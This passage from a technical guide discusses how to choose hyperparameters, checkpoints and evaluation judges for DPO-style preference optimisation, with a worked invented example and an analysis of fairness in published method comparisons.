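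Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that early stopping is not an option for DPO. They reason that nobody can monitor the win rate during training, and that the only alternative, the evaluation loss, is a poor substitute.

When several models were trained on UltraFeedback for a number of epochs, the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate. Higher loss was associated with a higher win rate. A developer who stopped each run when the loss began to rise would have missed part of the improvement in win rate.

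The other half of the argument is hard to accept, because they did what it rules out in their own experiments. They measured DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after each epoch and found that it rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. They also compared their method with two rivals at each method's best epoch. Rafailov and colleagues scored intermediate checkpoints with GPT-4, and Shi and colleagues did the same with a reward model. Training doesn't have to pause for a judge, because the script can save checkpoints for the developer to score on other hardware or after the run.

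Evaluation also takes modest computing time compared with training. For their 4-billion-parameter model on Dolci, Mahadik and colleagues report 1,787 GPU-hours of training for 18 configurations and 723 GPU-hours of evaluation. Each training run therefore took about 99 GPU-hours, and evaluating each checkpoint on eleven benchmarks with two judges took less than 4. Computing a single win rate on 500 validation prompts would take much less.

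Barla and colleagues' own method, PEPO, trains several small adapters on separate parts of the data and combines them so that a response is likely only if all of them give it a reasonable probability. With enough adapters, the win rate levelled off instead of falling, but using too many lowered it for two of the models because each adapter had less data. A developer therefore still has to look at responses and measure win rates to choose the number of adapters.

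The practical limits of scoring checkpoints are less severe. Scoring misses a best point that falls between two saved checkpoints, and choosing the highest of many noisy win rates introduces selection bias. These are good reasons to choose the save interval and the number of prompts carefully, but not to go back to validation loss.

Zhang and Ranganath give a theoretical argument for preferring win rate. They argue that if preference data are the only evidence of quality, a score should be higher when people are more likely to prefer the response, and should weight each prompt and response by how often it occurs in use. They prove that only a win rate, or a win rate computed after applying an increasing function to each preference probability, meets both requirements. Pair accuracy fails the second because it gives every pair the same weight, however rarely the model would write either response.

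### Scoring responses with a reward model

A reward model is a useful middle option for screening many checkpoints before a stronger judge compares the best few. The trained model writes one response per validation prompt, and the reward model scores each response. This needs no comparison response or commercial judge, and a small reward model can score thousands of responses quickly.

Averaging the scores can mislead. Suppose a candidate's responses score 0.1 lower than the SFT model's on 90% of prompts and 2 higher on the other 10%. Its average is 0.11 higher, although it would lose nine comparisons out of ten. The developer can avoid this by using the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the candidate's response scores higher than the SFT model's.

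The larger risk is that the reward model is wrong. It is unreliable on unfamiliar responses, and Rafailov and colleagues note that it may also have learned an accidental association, such as one between length or confident phrasing and quality. PPO training pushes directly towards responses that exploit these errors, so the reward model used in training cannot be used to decide when to stop. A reward model fitted to different data is safer, though it may share some of the errors.

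The training objective is more informative in reinforcement learning than in DPO, because it scores the model's own responses. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with many versions of a reinforcement learning objective, varying β, the source of the reward and how preferences were converted into rewards. Across the runs, better training loss correlated with a higher win rate, and it predicted win rate better than β or the source of the reward did.

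However, that experiment could not reveal over-optimisation against human preferences, because the same judge model relabelled the preference data and measured the final win rates. A response that exploited a flaw in that judge would have counted as a real improvement.

### Choosing a judge and a comparison

A judged win rate depends on the opponent's responses as well as the candidate's. The SFT model is a convenient opponent, but it becomes less useful once most candidates beat it easily. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small difference in quality changes the win rate most when the win rate is near 50%. At 90% the change is smaller, and although the sampling error also shrinks, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many prompts as at 50% to detect the same difference. A stronger opponent, such as a good candidate from an earlier search, solves this, provided the developer rescores every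 remaining candidate against it.

The order of the responses also matters. In MT-Bench, Mahadik and colleagues always put the candidate's response first. If a judge gives the first response a fixed advantage, every candidate's win rate rises by a similar amount and their ranking mostly stays the same, but the improvement over the SFT model looks larger or smaller than it is. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of verdicts, so a developer might use one random order for screening and both orders for the finalists.

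#### Length

Length bias is more serious for selection because DPO lengthens some candidates' responses more than others', which can change the ranking. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its log-probability relative to the reference model. Length explained more of the variation in their 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more in models that had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one held close to the reference model, learns simple features such as length first.

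Developers should record the average response length next to every win rate. They can also apply the length-controlled regression from AlpacaEval 2, or recompute the win rate on only those prompts where the two responses have similar lengths. Recomputing on similar-length responses is easy to understand, but it uses fewer prompts, and those may not be typical. If a candidate leads on the raw win rate but trails after either correction, its lead probably comes from length.

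#### Using the same judge to select and report

The score on a fresh test split still reflects the judge's own preferences. It correctly estimates how often this judge prefers the model, but may overstate how often users would.

GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, so if it also selects the checkpoint and judges the final comparison, every stage relies on the same judge. At least one reported result should come from a judge in another model family. For an important release, a few hundred human comparisons are better still.

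Two judges can agree on the overall ranking of configurations and still differ on individual benchmarks. Mahadik and colleagues' two judges agreed closely on the overall chat ranking for every Qwen3 model except the smallest. On MT-Bench alone, the correlation between them was 0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.45 for the largest. Averaging several chat benchmarks evidently cancels some of each judge's individual biases. It can't cancel a bias that both judges share, and most judge models probably share a bias towards longer responses.

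The overall rankings did not agree at 0.6 billion parameters, and the Elo ratings disagreed most. Their correlation was −0.73, and the judges' lists of the five best configurations had only one in common, whereas two random lists would share two or three. On Arena-Hard the correlation was still 0.53. Mahadik and colleagues suggest that a model this small may produce responses too similar for the judges to tell apart. The Elo procedure also samples the responses and verdicts at random, so repeating it would give somewhat different scores.

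This case shows the risk of using a very small model to save money on a search. A developer can test for the problem by having a second judge score the same responses, which requires no new training or generation. If the two judges rank the candidates differently, the developer can add prompts, ask people to compare the leading candidates, or accept that the evidence doesn't favour any of them.

### When benchmarks favour different models

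Chat benchmarks mostly agree about which configuration is best. For each Qwen3 size, Mahadik and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks. The average was between 0.47 and 0.84 for the four chat benchmarks, but only between −0.10 and 0.27 for the seven benchmarks without a judge. Those seven measure different skills, and a setting that helps with one can harm another, so their low agreement doesn't mean they are bad tests.

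A single chat benchmark can still be an outlier. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the Elo ratings ranked the nine configurations almost identically, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, but AlpacaEval 2 correlated negatively with all three. Mahadik and colleagues suspect this is because AlpacaEval 2's judge gives its verdict without an explanation and is scored on the probabilities of two one-token answers. They did not test this, but the disagreement is a good reason to use at least two chat benchmarks for selection.

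The sharper conflict is between chat quality and performance on benchmarks with fixed answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for the chat benchmarks was a fifth of the best one for the fixed-answer benchmarks. The best configuration for each group is on the Pareto frontier, meaning no other configuration tried was at least as good on both groups and better on one. Which of the two is better depends on what the model is for, so more evaluation prompts would not settle it.

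The weights in an average implicitly set how much each benchmark matters. In Mahadik and colleagues' overall score, the seven benchmarks without a judge have 64% of the total weight. When they gave the benchmarks with and without a judge half the weight each, the preferred learning rate fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the next size up. They also recalculated the overall score many times on random selections of the benchmarks. The original winner came first in only 48% to 71% of these trials, depending on model size.

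A failed run can also distort averages of standardised scores, such as this one. Suppose nine candidates score between 70% and 74% in mathematics, and the developer adds a failed run that scores 20%. The standard deviation grows about twelvefold, so differences in mathematics scores have almost no effect on the ranking of the other nine. Removing failed runs before standardising avoids this.

### Selecting under constraints

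A constraint makes the trade-off explicit. The developer chooses the candidate with the highest win rate among those that meet a minimum standard on everything else. For mathematics, the rule could be

maximise W, subject to M ≥ M_SFT − t

where W is the candidate's win rate, M is its score on held-out mathematics questions, M_SFT is the SFT model's score and t is the largest drop the developer will accept. If the candidate with the best win rate, 61%, has lost five points in mathematics and the next best, at 59%, has lost half a point, a t of 2 selects the second.

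Safety needs its own constraint because ordinary validation prompts contain few unsafe requests, so a win rate on them can miss a serious failure. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, for example, DPO training meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests more than halved its refusal rate. The developer should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass.

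Setting t to zero works badly when scores are noisy, even if the aim is no loss in mathematics. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the candidate and the SFT model differ in correctness on 12% of them. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.12/1000), or about 1.1 percentage points. A candidate that is exactly as good as the SFT model will score below it about half the time. With three independent constraints of this kind, only about one in eight candidates that match the SFT model on all three measures would pass.

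If t is 2 points, a candidate with no real loss passes each test about 97% of the time, and all three about 90% of the time. But a candidate that has really lost 2 points on a test still passes it half the time. This may be acceptable for mathematics, where a small loss does little harm.

For safety, it makes more sense to require evidence that the drop is smaller than t. The developer can do this by adding 1.64 standard errors to the measured drop and accepting the candidate only if the total is below t. A candidate whose true loss is 2 points then passes only 5% of the time. At the same rate of disagreement, a candidate with no loss passes only about 57% of the time with 1,000 test requests, but about 98% of the time with 4,000. A strict safety constraint therefore needs a much larger set of prompts than a search for the highest win rate, although the developer can reserve the larger set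 for candidates that have passed the other tests.

The developer should set the limits before seeing the scores, because it is easy to find a reason to relax a limit that excludes a favoured candidate. Constraints also create selection bias, since a candidate that only just passes may have been lucky. The developer should therefore measure the constrained quantities on the test split as well as the win rate. If no candidate passes, only the SFT model meets the standard. The search has probably covered settings that move the model too far, and the obvious next step is to try lower learning rates or earlier checkpoints.

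## Running the search and choosing the checkpoint

This section uses an invented example. A developer wants to run DPO on an SFT model with 8 billion parameters and has 115,200 training pairs, so one epoch takes 900 steps with batches of 128. The developer has set aside 400 validation prompts and 800 test prompts, and compares candidates by their win rate against the SFT model.

The developer writes a short plan before the first run, while there are no scores to influence the choices. The plan gives the hyperparameter ranges to search, the steps at which to save a checkpoint, the rules for dropping weak runs and picking a checkpoint, and the limits on other scores, such as mathematics.

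The starting grid combines learning rates of 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Each run saves a checkpoint every 150 steps, so the developer can compare runs at the same point in training. The table shows how the search proceeds.

| Stage | Runs | Checkpoints scored | Training, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the starting grid to step 300 | 12 | 24 | 4 |
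| Continue the better half to step 900 | 6 of the 12 | 24 | 4 |
| Extend the grid beyond its edge | 2 new | 12 | 2 |
| All candidates | 14 | 60 | 10 |
| Repeat two finalists with two new seeds | 4 new | 6, not candidates | 4 |

Mahadik and colleagues used 1,578 GPU-hours to train 15 configurations of a model this size for about 2,030 steps each. At that rate, 900 steps take about 47 GPU-hours, and the search for the 60 candidates takes about 470. Training all 14 configurations to the end would have added the compute of four full runs, the same amount that the repeats with new seeds require. Scoring the 60 candidates requires 24,000 responses and at least as many verdicts.

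### Grid, random and two-stage search

With a grid, the developer can easily compare learning rates at the same β, see whether the best β changes with the learning rate, and notice when the best result is at the edge of the grid. But the grid's 12 runs test only four learning rates. Twelve random draws would test 12, which helps if the learning rate matters much more than β. If a fifth of the search range gives good results, 12 random draws have a 93% chance of including at least one good configuration, whatever the shape of that region.

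With two hyperparameters and about a dozen runs, a grid is usually better because its results are easier to interpret. Random search makes more sense when the developer also wants to tune the dataset size or SimPO's γ. A grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters would need 256 runs, whereas a random search can stop after any number.

A two-stage search tunes one hyperparameter at a time. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) used one to tune DPO, SimPO and their own method, which repeats DPO from the SFT model with an already trained model as the reference. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1. They then tried four other learning rates with each of the two best values. This takes 15 runs, whereas trying every combination would take 35.

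Searching in two stages relies on the best β staying roughly the same when the learning rate changes. That is a risky assumption for DPO, because both settings affect how far the model moves. Carrying two values of β into the second stage reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a β that does badly at 6 × 10⁻⁷ is not tried at any other learning rate. The ranges also look too narrow. Of the 16 settings that Pan and colleagues selected, 9 had a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the highest they tried, and they selected the smallest β in two of the four ordinary DPO searches.

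### Dropping weak configurations early

A run that looks bad a third of the way through will often finish badly. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their configurations at step 600, about 30% of the run, and compared this ranking with the final one. For the score combining all eleven benchmarks, the rank correlations were 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, in order from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest.

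For the 4-billion-parameter model, the configuration that scored best at step 600 also finished best, while the best configuration from the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave practically the worst result. A developer who can do only a little tuning should therefore do short runs of the target model, even if a smaller model in the same family has already been tuned thoroughly.

The early ranking is much less reliable for picking a single winner. On UltraFeedback, the correlation between the 1.7-billion-parameter model's early and final chat rankings was only 0.08 at 20% of training, but rose to 0.72 at 30%. For Llama 3.2 1B, the configuration that finished best first took the lead at step 1,400 of about 2,030, and lost it at the checkpoint before the final one.

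A rough calculation shows why it is worth keeping several runs after an early check. If 12 configurations have normally distributed scores, with a correlation of 0.63 between early and final scores, the early leader finishes first only about a third of the time. Keeping the top six at the early check retains the final winner about nine times in ten.

Early scores also favour configurations that learn quickly. By step 300, a run with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ has changed the model less than a run at 10⁻⁶, so it may have more room to improve. A run with a small β may be close to its peak and about to decline. If a developer drops such a run, its early checkpoints can remain candidates.

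In the example, each run starts with a learning-rate schedule set for all 900 steps, so the developer can continue it without retraining. At step 300, the three runs at 3 × 10⁻⁶ have started to repeat phrases. The three at 10⁻⁷ have win rates of 50% to 52%, and there is little reason to wait for them. With a warm-up over the first tenth of the steps, a run at 10⁻⁶ reaches the same summed learning rate by step 90 as a run at 10⁻⁷ does in all 900 steps. The developer drops the six runs at the highest and lowest rates and continues the six at the two middle rates.

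### Adaptive search

Adaptive methods use the results so far to decide what to train next. Mahadik and colleagues compared four of them with random search, using simulation instead of new training runs. They fitted four different surfaces to the results of their Qwen3 runs. Each surface predicts the chat score for any learning rate, β and checkpoint within the tested range. Each method then searched these surfaces 25 times for every model size.

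TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) and CQR (conformalised quantile regression) train every configuration to the end. TPE compares the settings that gave good and poor results and proposes new ones more typical of the good results. CQR predicts a range of likely scores for untested settings. ASHA (asynchronous successive halving) starts many runs and keeps roughly the better half at steps 400, 800 and 1,600. BOHB combines this kind of pruning with model-based proposals.

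Pruning 16 configurations by half at each check reduces the total training to about 13,700 steps, equivalent to 6.7 full runs instead of 16. Mahadik and colleagues placed the first check at step 400 because, for the two largest models, rankings at step 200 predicted the final rankings poorly.

With total training equal to about 16 full runs, the adaptive methods found somewhat better configurations than random search did. The table gives their average gain, measured in standard deviations of the chat score across configurations. An asterisk marks a gain whose 95% interval includes zero.

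| Fitted surface | TPE | CQR | ASHA | BOHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Nearest configuration | 0.04* | 0.09 | 0.01* | 0.03* |
| Average of 3 nearest | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Average of 5 nearest | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.02* | 0.06 |

Only CQR clearly beat random search on all four surfaces. The gains were small, given that random search already found configurations about one standard deviation above the average, and they varied with model size. On the Gaussian-process surface, ASHA gained 0.29 for the largest model, while no method gained more than 0.02 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With a budget of only two training runs, no method did detectably better than random search, because the budget usually ran out before the method could use the results of earlier trials. CQR, for example, starts with five random trials.

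These results probably overstate the benefit of adaptive search a little. The surfaces come from one training run per configuration, so the simulations leave out variation between seeds, which can lead a real search to favour a configuration that was only lucky. The budgets also exclude evaluation, and ASHA and BOHB need a judge to score checkpoints during training. For a first search of a dozen runs, a grid with one early check gets much of the benefit and is simpler to set up. An adaptive method is worth setting up when the developer can do 16 or more runs, especially for a large model.

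### Extending the grid

If the best configuration is at the edge of the grid, the best value may lie beyond it. When Mahadik and colleagues added learning rates below 10⁻⁶, the lower edge of their shared grid, the best overall rate moved down for the 14-billion-parameter model but not for the 8-billion-parameter one. The best β for both models was also at the lower edge of its range, but they did not test lower values.

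In the example, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with a β of 0.01 leads after the six runs. The learning rate is inside the grid, but the β is at its lower edge, so the developer trains two more runs with a β of 0.003, at the two middle learning rates. Their best checkpoints score 59.0% and 57.5%, below the leader's 62.5%, so the developer stops. If either had won, the developer would have tried a β of 0.001 next.

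Extending the grid slightly increases the selection bias because it adds candidates. Going from 48 to 60 equally good candidates raises that bias by less than a tenth of the score's standard error, which is a small drawback compared with missing a better region.

### Which checkpoint to keep

The leading run in the example has these validation win rates:

| Step | 150 | 300 | 450 | 600 | 750 | 900 |
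|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 54.5% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 60.0% |

The most common rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest score, here step 600. Noise in the scores can make this rule pick a weaker checkpoint over a better one.

A more cautious rule is to keep the earliest checkpoint whose score is within one standard error of the highest. The highest score, 62.5%, has a standard error of 2.4 points, so any score of at least 60.1% qualifies, and the earliest such checkpoint is step 450. Because the checkpoints answered the same prompts, the standard error of the difference between their scores is a better measure. If the judge's verdicts on steps 450 and 600 differ for 16% of the prompts, that standard error is √(0.16/400), or 2.0 points, and step 450 is still the earliest to qualify.

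This rule suits DPO in one respect, since stopping a little early tends to do less harm than stopping late. But it can miss real improvement, and it misses more when there are fewer validation prompts. With 100 prompts and the same scores, the standard error would be 4.8 points and the rule would choose step 300. Early checkpoints are also saved while the learning rate is still high.

The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint, and it is surprisingly hard to beat in supervised fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues compared it with choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on validation questions, and with choosing the one that agreed most often with the majority answer across the run's checkpoints. The table gives the gains on separate test questions in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the comparison with the last checkpoint.

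| Runs | Rule | Gain over lowest validation loss | Gain over last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on mathematics | Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| 60 on mathematics | Agreement | 0.85 | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) |
| 12 on commonsense | Accuracy | 1.05 | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| 12 on commonsense | Agreement | 1.08 | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |

Both rules clearly beat validation loss, but neither showed a clear gain over the last checkpoint. Choosing by validation loss gave worse models than keeping the last checkpoint, by 0.70 points on the mathematics runs, so a rule can beat validation loss without improving on the last checkpoint. Anyone who reports that a selection rule beats validation loss should therefore also compare the rule with the last checkpoint, which needs no validation data.

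In the original set of 75 runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 points on the test questions, so a selection rule had room to improve results. But the learning rate fell linearly throughout each run, so the last checkpoint had the full benefit of the decay and was usually close to the best. The averages also combine set-ups with different results, since choosing by accuracy helped in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and hurt in the other 10.

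Preference optimisation gives more reason than supervised training to look at earlier checkpoints, because over-optimisation can make the last one clearly worse. The supervised results don't rule out a large gain from selection when this happens. But not every DPO run declines. When Pan and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models for two epochs instead of one, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 10.5% to 11.0% for one model and from 36.3% to 35.2% for the other. Changes this small could easily be noise.

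A reasonable compromise is to treat the last checkpoint as the default and keep an earlier one only if it leads by more than one standard error of the difference. This is a weak test, and a developer with more prompts can require a larger lead. In the example, the verdicts on steps 600 and 900 differ for 20% of the prompts, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Step 600 leads by 2.5 points, so the developer keeps it.

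In reinforcement learning, the model at the checkpoint with the highest reward may have learned to repeat a few high-reward responses. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) trained small language models with PPO and DPO to write sentences to which another model assigned high probability. To avoid selecting a model that had lost its variety, they stopped training early by a rule that balanced reward against the diversity of the output.

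A win rate based on one response per prompt can miss this loss of variety. A developer can check for it by sampling several responses to each of a few dozen prompts and counting how many are nearly identical. Variety matters more for a model that writes stories than for one that solves equations, so it works best to set a limit on near-identical responses in advance, alongside the limits for mathematics and safety.

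### Repeating the finalists with new seeds

The 60 candidates come from one seed per configuration, so a configuration may lead because of a lucky order of training pairs. The developer should retrain the two or three best configurations with new seeds before treating one as better than another.

Tamine and colleagues tested whether the order of preference datasets affects a model by comparing the effect of reordering them with the effect of changing the seed. They trained on the same sequence with several seeds and measured how much the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses varied between runs on held-out pairs. Reordering the datasets changed these gaps by no more than twice as much as changing the seed did. Similarly, if the win rates of two configurations differ by no more than those of two seeds of the same configuration, a developer has little basis for preferring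 either.

In the example, the finalists are the leader and the run with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.01, whose last checkpoint scored 61.5%. The developer retrains each with two new seeds and scores the new runs at the step already selected.

| Configuration | Step | Original seed | New seeds | Average of new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶, β = 0.01 | 600 | 62.5% | 60.5%, 61.0% | 60.75% |
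| 3 × 10⁻⁷, β = 0.01 | 900 | 61.5% | 59.0%, 60.0% | 59.5% |

The fairest comparison uses only the new seeds, because the original runs were chosen partly through good luck. On the new seeds, the leader is still ahead by 1.25 points. This is weak evidence with only two seeds per configuration, but it gives no reason to change the choice. The averages may still be too high, since the developer reused the 400 prompts used to select the two configurations. Testing on a few hundred spare validation prompts would remove this problem.

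The developer also scores the last checkpoints of the leader's two new runs, at 60.0% and 60.5%. In these runs, step 600 beats the last checkpoint by half a point on average, compared with 2.5 points in the original run. Most of the apparent late decline was probably luck, so someone who reuses this configuration could just as well train to the end.

The developer has to state in the plan which model will be released. Releasing the best of three seeds would turn the new runs into additional candidates. Here the developer plans to release the original run and use the repeats only to choose between configurations.

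### Running the test once

Before generating any test responses, the developer records the exact checkpoint file chosen, the test prompts, the comparison responses, the judge and its instructions, and the sampling settings. The record also lists any other model that will be tested, such as the last checkpoint of the same run, and states that its result will not change the choice.

The chosen model gets the equivalent of 472 wins on the 800 test prompts, for a win rate of 59.0%. Its standard error is

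√(0.59 × 0.41 / 800) = 0.0174

or 1.74 percentage points. The 95% interval is 59.0 ± 1.96 × 1.74, which runs from 55.6% to 62.4%. Ties make the true standard error slightly smaller than this formula gives. Because the test prompts are fresh, the interval needs no correction for the 60 candidates.

The test score is 3.5 points below the validation score of 62.5%. Some of this drop is selection bias and some is ordinary sampling error. The difference between scores on two separate sets of this size has a standard error of about 3.0 points, so a drop of 3.5 is no cause for concern. The developer reports the result like this:

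The chosen model had a win rate of 59.0% against the SFT model on 800 test prompts (95% interval 55.6% to 62.4%). It scored highest of 60 candidates on 400 separate validation prompts, where its win rate was 62.5%.

The report should also name the judge and say that the interval applies only to this trained model, since it does not include the variation between training runs of the same configuration. To estimate the configuration's average performance, the developer would have to plan in advance to test all three seeds and report their mean.

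### When the test result disappoints

If the test win rate had been 52.0%, with an interval from 48.5% to 55.5%, the data would be compatible with no improvement over the SFT model. The developer should report that figure, and keeping the SFT model would be sensible.

Testing the other finalist as well and reporting whichever does better would turn the test split into a validation split. If the developer tested three equally good models with independent errors and reported the best score, that score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. Changing the selection rule after seeing the test result causes the same kind of bias, even if the new rule sounds more principled.

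A drop from 62.5% to 52.0% is also too large to attribute to selection bias and sampling error without further checks. The developer should look for prompts shared between the training and validation data, a change in the judge, or a difference in how the test prompts are formatted. A disappointing score alone doesn't justify rerunning the test, but if the test itself has a fault, such as a missing system prompt, the developer can fix it and run the same checkpoint again. The developer should then report both scores and explain the fault.

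The developer can also search again for a better model. They can then add the 800 old test prompts to the validation split, which gives the next search 1,200 prompts for comparing candidates. The new model's final score has to come from test prompts the developer has not yet used.

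## Comparing methods and reading published comparisons

A typical paper on preference optimisation introduces a new loss and reports that it beats DPO. The researchers first had to choose a learning rate, a β and a checkpoint for each method, so the result depends on those choices as well as on the losses. If they searched more options for one method than for the other, it may score higher for that reason alone.

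### Three unfair comparisons

The most obvious problem is comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) say in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* that researchers commonly run a grid search for the new method but leave the baseline at fixed defaults. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B, lowering β from the usual 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by about two points, so a new method that only matched tuned DPO would have beaten DPO at the default β.

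Unequal tuning budgets are harder to spot. A method's tuning budget is the number of candidates, or the amount of compute, used to find its best reported result. Trying 40 configurations of a method will usually turn up a better one than trying 5. The improvement will show up on new prompts, but it comes from the longer search.

Some researchers also choose settings using the same benchmark they report results on, which inflates every method's score (see the section on selection bias). If all the methods had the same number of candidates and equally noisy scores, the inflation is about equal and the ranking is right on average. But a reader still can't fairly compare these scores with a score from a paper that used a separate test split.

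The ranking becomes biased when the budgets or the noise differ. Suppose two equally good methods have 20 equally good candidates each, but one method's scores have an error of 1.5 points and the other's have an error of 0.9 because they are averaged over several runs. Each method's best score will be too high, by about 2.8 points for the first and 1.7 for the second, so the noisier method will appear to be 1.1 points better.

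The bias is also smaller for a method that is more sensitive to its settings, because its candidates differ more in true quality. With 20 candidates and an error of 1.5 points, the formula from Hu and Tang gives a bias of 2.7 points if true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1.3 points if it has a standard deviation of 3. Selecting on the reported benchmark can therefore inflate the less sensitive method's score more, even when both methods have equal budgets.

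A fresh test split removes the selection bias from all these comparisons, but it doesn't correct for a baseline that nobody tuned or that had a quarter as many runs as the other method.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an equal budget. One option is to try the same number of values for every hyperparameter. With four values each, SimPO gets four times as many runs as DPO, because it has γ as well as β. Another option is to give each method equal computing time. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO took about 20% less time per run than a standard DPO implementation, since it needs no reference model, so 12 DPO runs take about as long as 15 SimPO runs. Equal computing time is probably the most useful standard for a developer choosing a method. But even that isn't enough for a fair comparison if the researchers know from experience which ranges work for their own method and have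 to guess the ranges for the others.

### Expected best performance

Which method is better can depend on how much tuning the user can do. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the expected best validation score as a function of the number of configurations tried. Researchers can calculate this from the scores of all the runs in their search, without extra training.

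Suppose a search produced N scores, sorted from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_N. If someone draws n configurations at random from this search, with repeats allowed, the expected best score is

E(n) = Σ vᵢ · [ (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ ]

The term (i/N)ⁿ is the chance that all n draws fall among the i lowest scores. Subtracting the same chance for i − 1 leaves the chance that vᵢ is the best score drawn.

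In an invented example, method A has win rates of 44%, 50%, 54%, 58% and 64% in five configurations, and method B has 56%, 57%, 58%, 59% and 60%. With two draws, the five scores have weights of 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best score is 57.8% for A and 58.8% for B.

| Configurations tried | Expected best, method A | Expected best, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 58.0% |
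| 2 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 4 | 60.9% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 63.3% | 59.9% |

A paper that reported only the best run would put A ahead by four points. B is the better choice for someone who can do only one or two runs, and A is better with more.

The curve describes random draws from the ranges the researchers searched. If those ranges include many very poor settings for one method, that method's curve starts too low. The estimate also can't exceed the best score in the search, so it is unreliable for budgets close to or above N.

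Selection bias grows with every extra draw, so the curve rises too steeply. Researchers can avoid this by still ranking the configurations by validation score but replacing vᵢ in the sum with each configuration's test score. The result estimates how well the chosen model will perform on new prompts.

### DPO and SimPO away from their best settings

Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO across their full hyperparameter grids. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, on one dataset about safety and helpfulness and tested it on prompts from another. A reward model scored the responses.

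At their best settings, DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO had average reward scores within 0.05 points of one another, at around 1.6. SimPO's best model won 51.1% of direct comparisons with DPO's best and lost 47.5%. The methods differed more in response length and KL divergence. Compared with DPO's best model, SimPO's wrote responses that were 23% shorter and had a 21% lower KL divergence. Length-normalised DPO's responses were 16% shorter than DPO's, and its KL divergence was 26% lower.

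Ahrabian and colleagues then compared each method's 75th-percentile run, the one that did better than three quarters of the runs with that method. DPO's performance dropped more sharply than that of the other two methods, and its win rate against SimPO fell from 47.5% at the best settings to 44.3%. Many DPO runs had learned almost nothing beyond the SFT model. SimPO and length-normalised DPO also had better average scores across the grid, and they recommend SimPO as the starting point for someone with a small budget.

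This result is harder to interpret because the methods were tested over different ranges of β. The range was 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, a factor of 50, but only 1 to 3.5 for length-normalised DPO and 1 to 2.5 for SimPO. A wider range includes more poor settings, which lowers the 75th percentile even if the method is no more fragile. DPO did best here at low values of β, so a range of 0.01 to 0.1 might have closed some of the gap. But published DPO runs have used values up to 0.5, so a developer who takes β from the literature could easily choose a weak setting.

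The search also covered 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, compared with 5 values of β for DPO, each combined with the same learning rates and numbers of epochs. SimPO's small lead at the best settings could come from the larger number of tries.

Ahrabian and colleagues chose their SFT checkpoint by its performance on the test set. All three methods started from that checkpoint, so the choice doesn't directly favour any of them, but the absolute scores may be slightly high. Their main safeguard is showing the distribution of results over all the settings, not just the best results. The experiments cover only one model and one pair of datasets. They took about 86,000 GPU-hours, which is why few groups run comparisons like this.

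### Eight methods in one search

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), is the broadest comparison so far. They trained models with eight losses, starting from the same SFT model each time, and searched over β and the learning rate for every loss.

Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. These are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation). The other four are pointwise and have separate terms that raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's. These are ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), NCA (noise contrastive alignment), Cal-DPO (a calibrated version of DPO) and APO-Zero (a form of anchored preference optimisation).

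ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, and each combined supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised part into a separate stage and added a β to what remained:

ORPO: −log σ( β(o_w − o_l) )

ASFT: −log σ( βo_w ) − log σ( −βo_l )

Here o is log( p/(1 − p) ), and p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities of the chosen response (w) or the rejected one (l). At β = 1, these are the original preference terms.

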